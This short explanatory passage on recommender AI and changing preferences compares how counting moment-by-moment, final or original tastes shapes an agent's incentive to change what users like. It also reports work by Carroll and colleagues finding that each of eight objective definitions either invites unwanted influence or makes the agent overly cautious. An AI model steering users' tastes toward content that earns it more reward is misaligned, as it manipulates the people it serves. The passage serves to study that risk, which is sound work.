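If the tastes at each moment count, a short horizon removes the agent's incentive to change them, unless the first gossip video already gives more reward than a documentary. If the final tastes count, even the most short-sighted agent has a reason to change them. Counting only the original tastes removes the incentive, but a service that followed this rule would keep showing an adult the programmes they liked as a child.

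Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can only partly reduce unwanted influence. They compare eight ways of defining what an agent should optimise when preferences can change, and conclude that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious.
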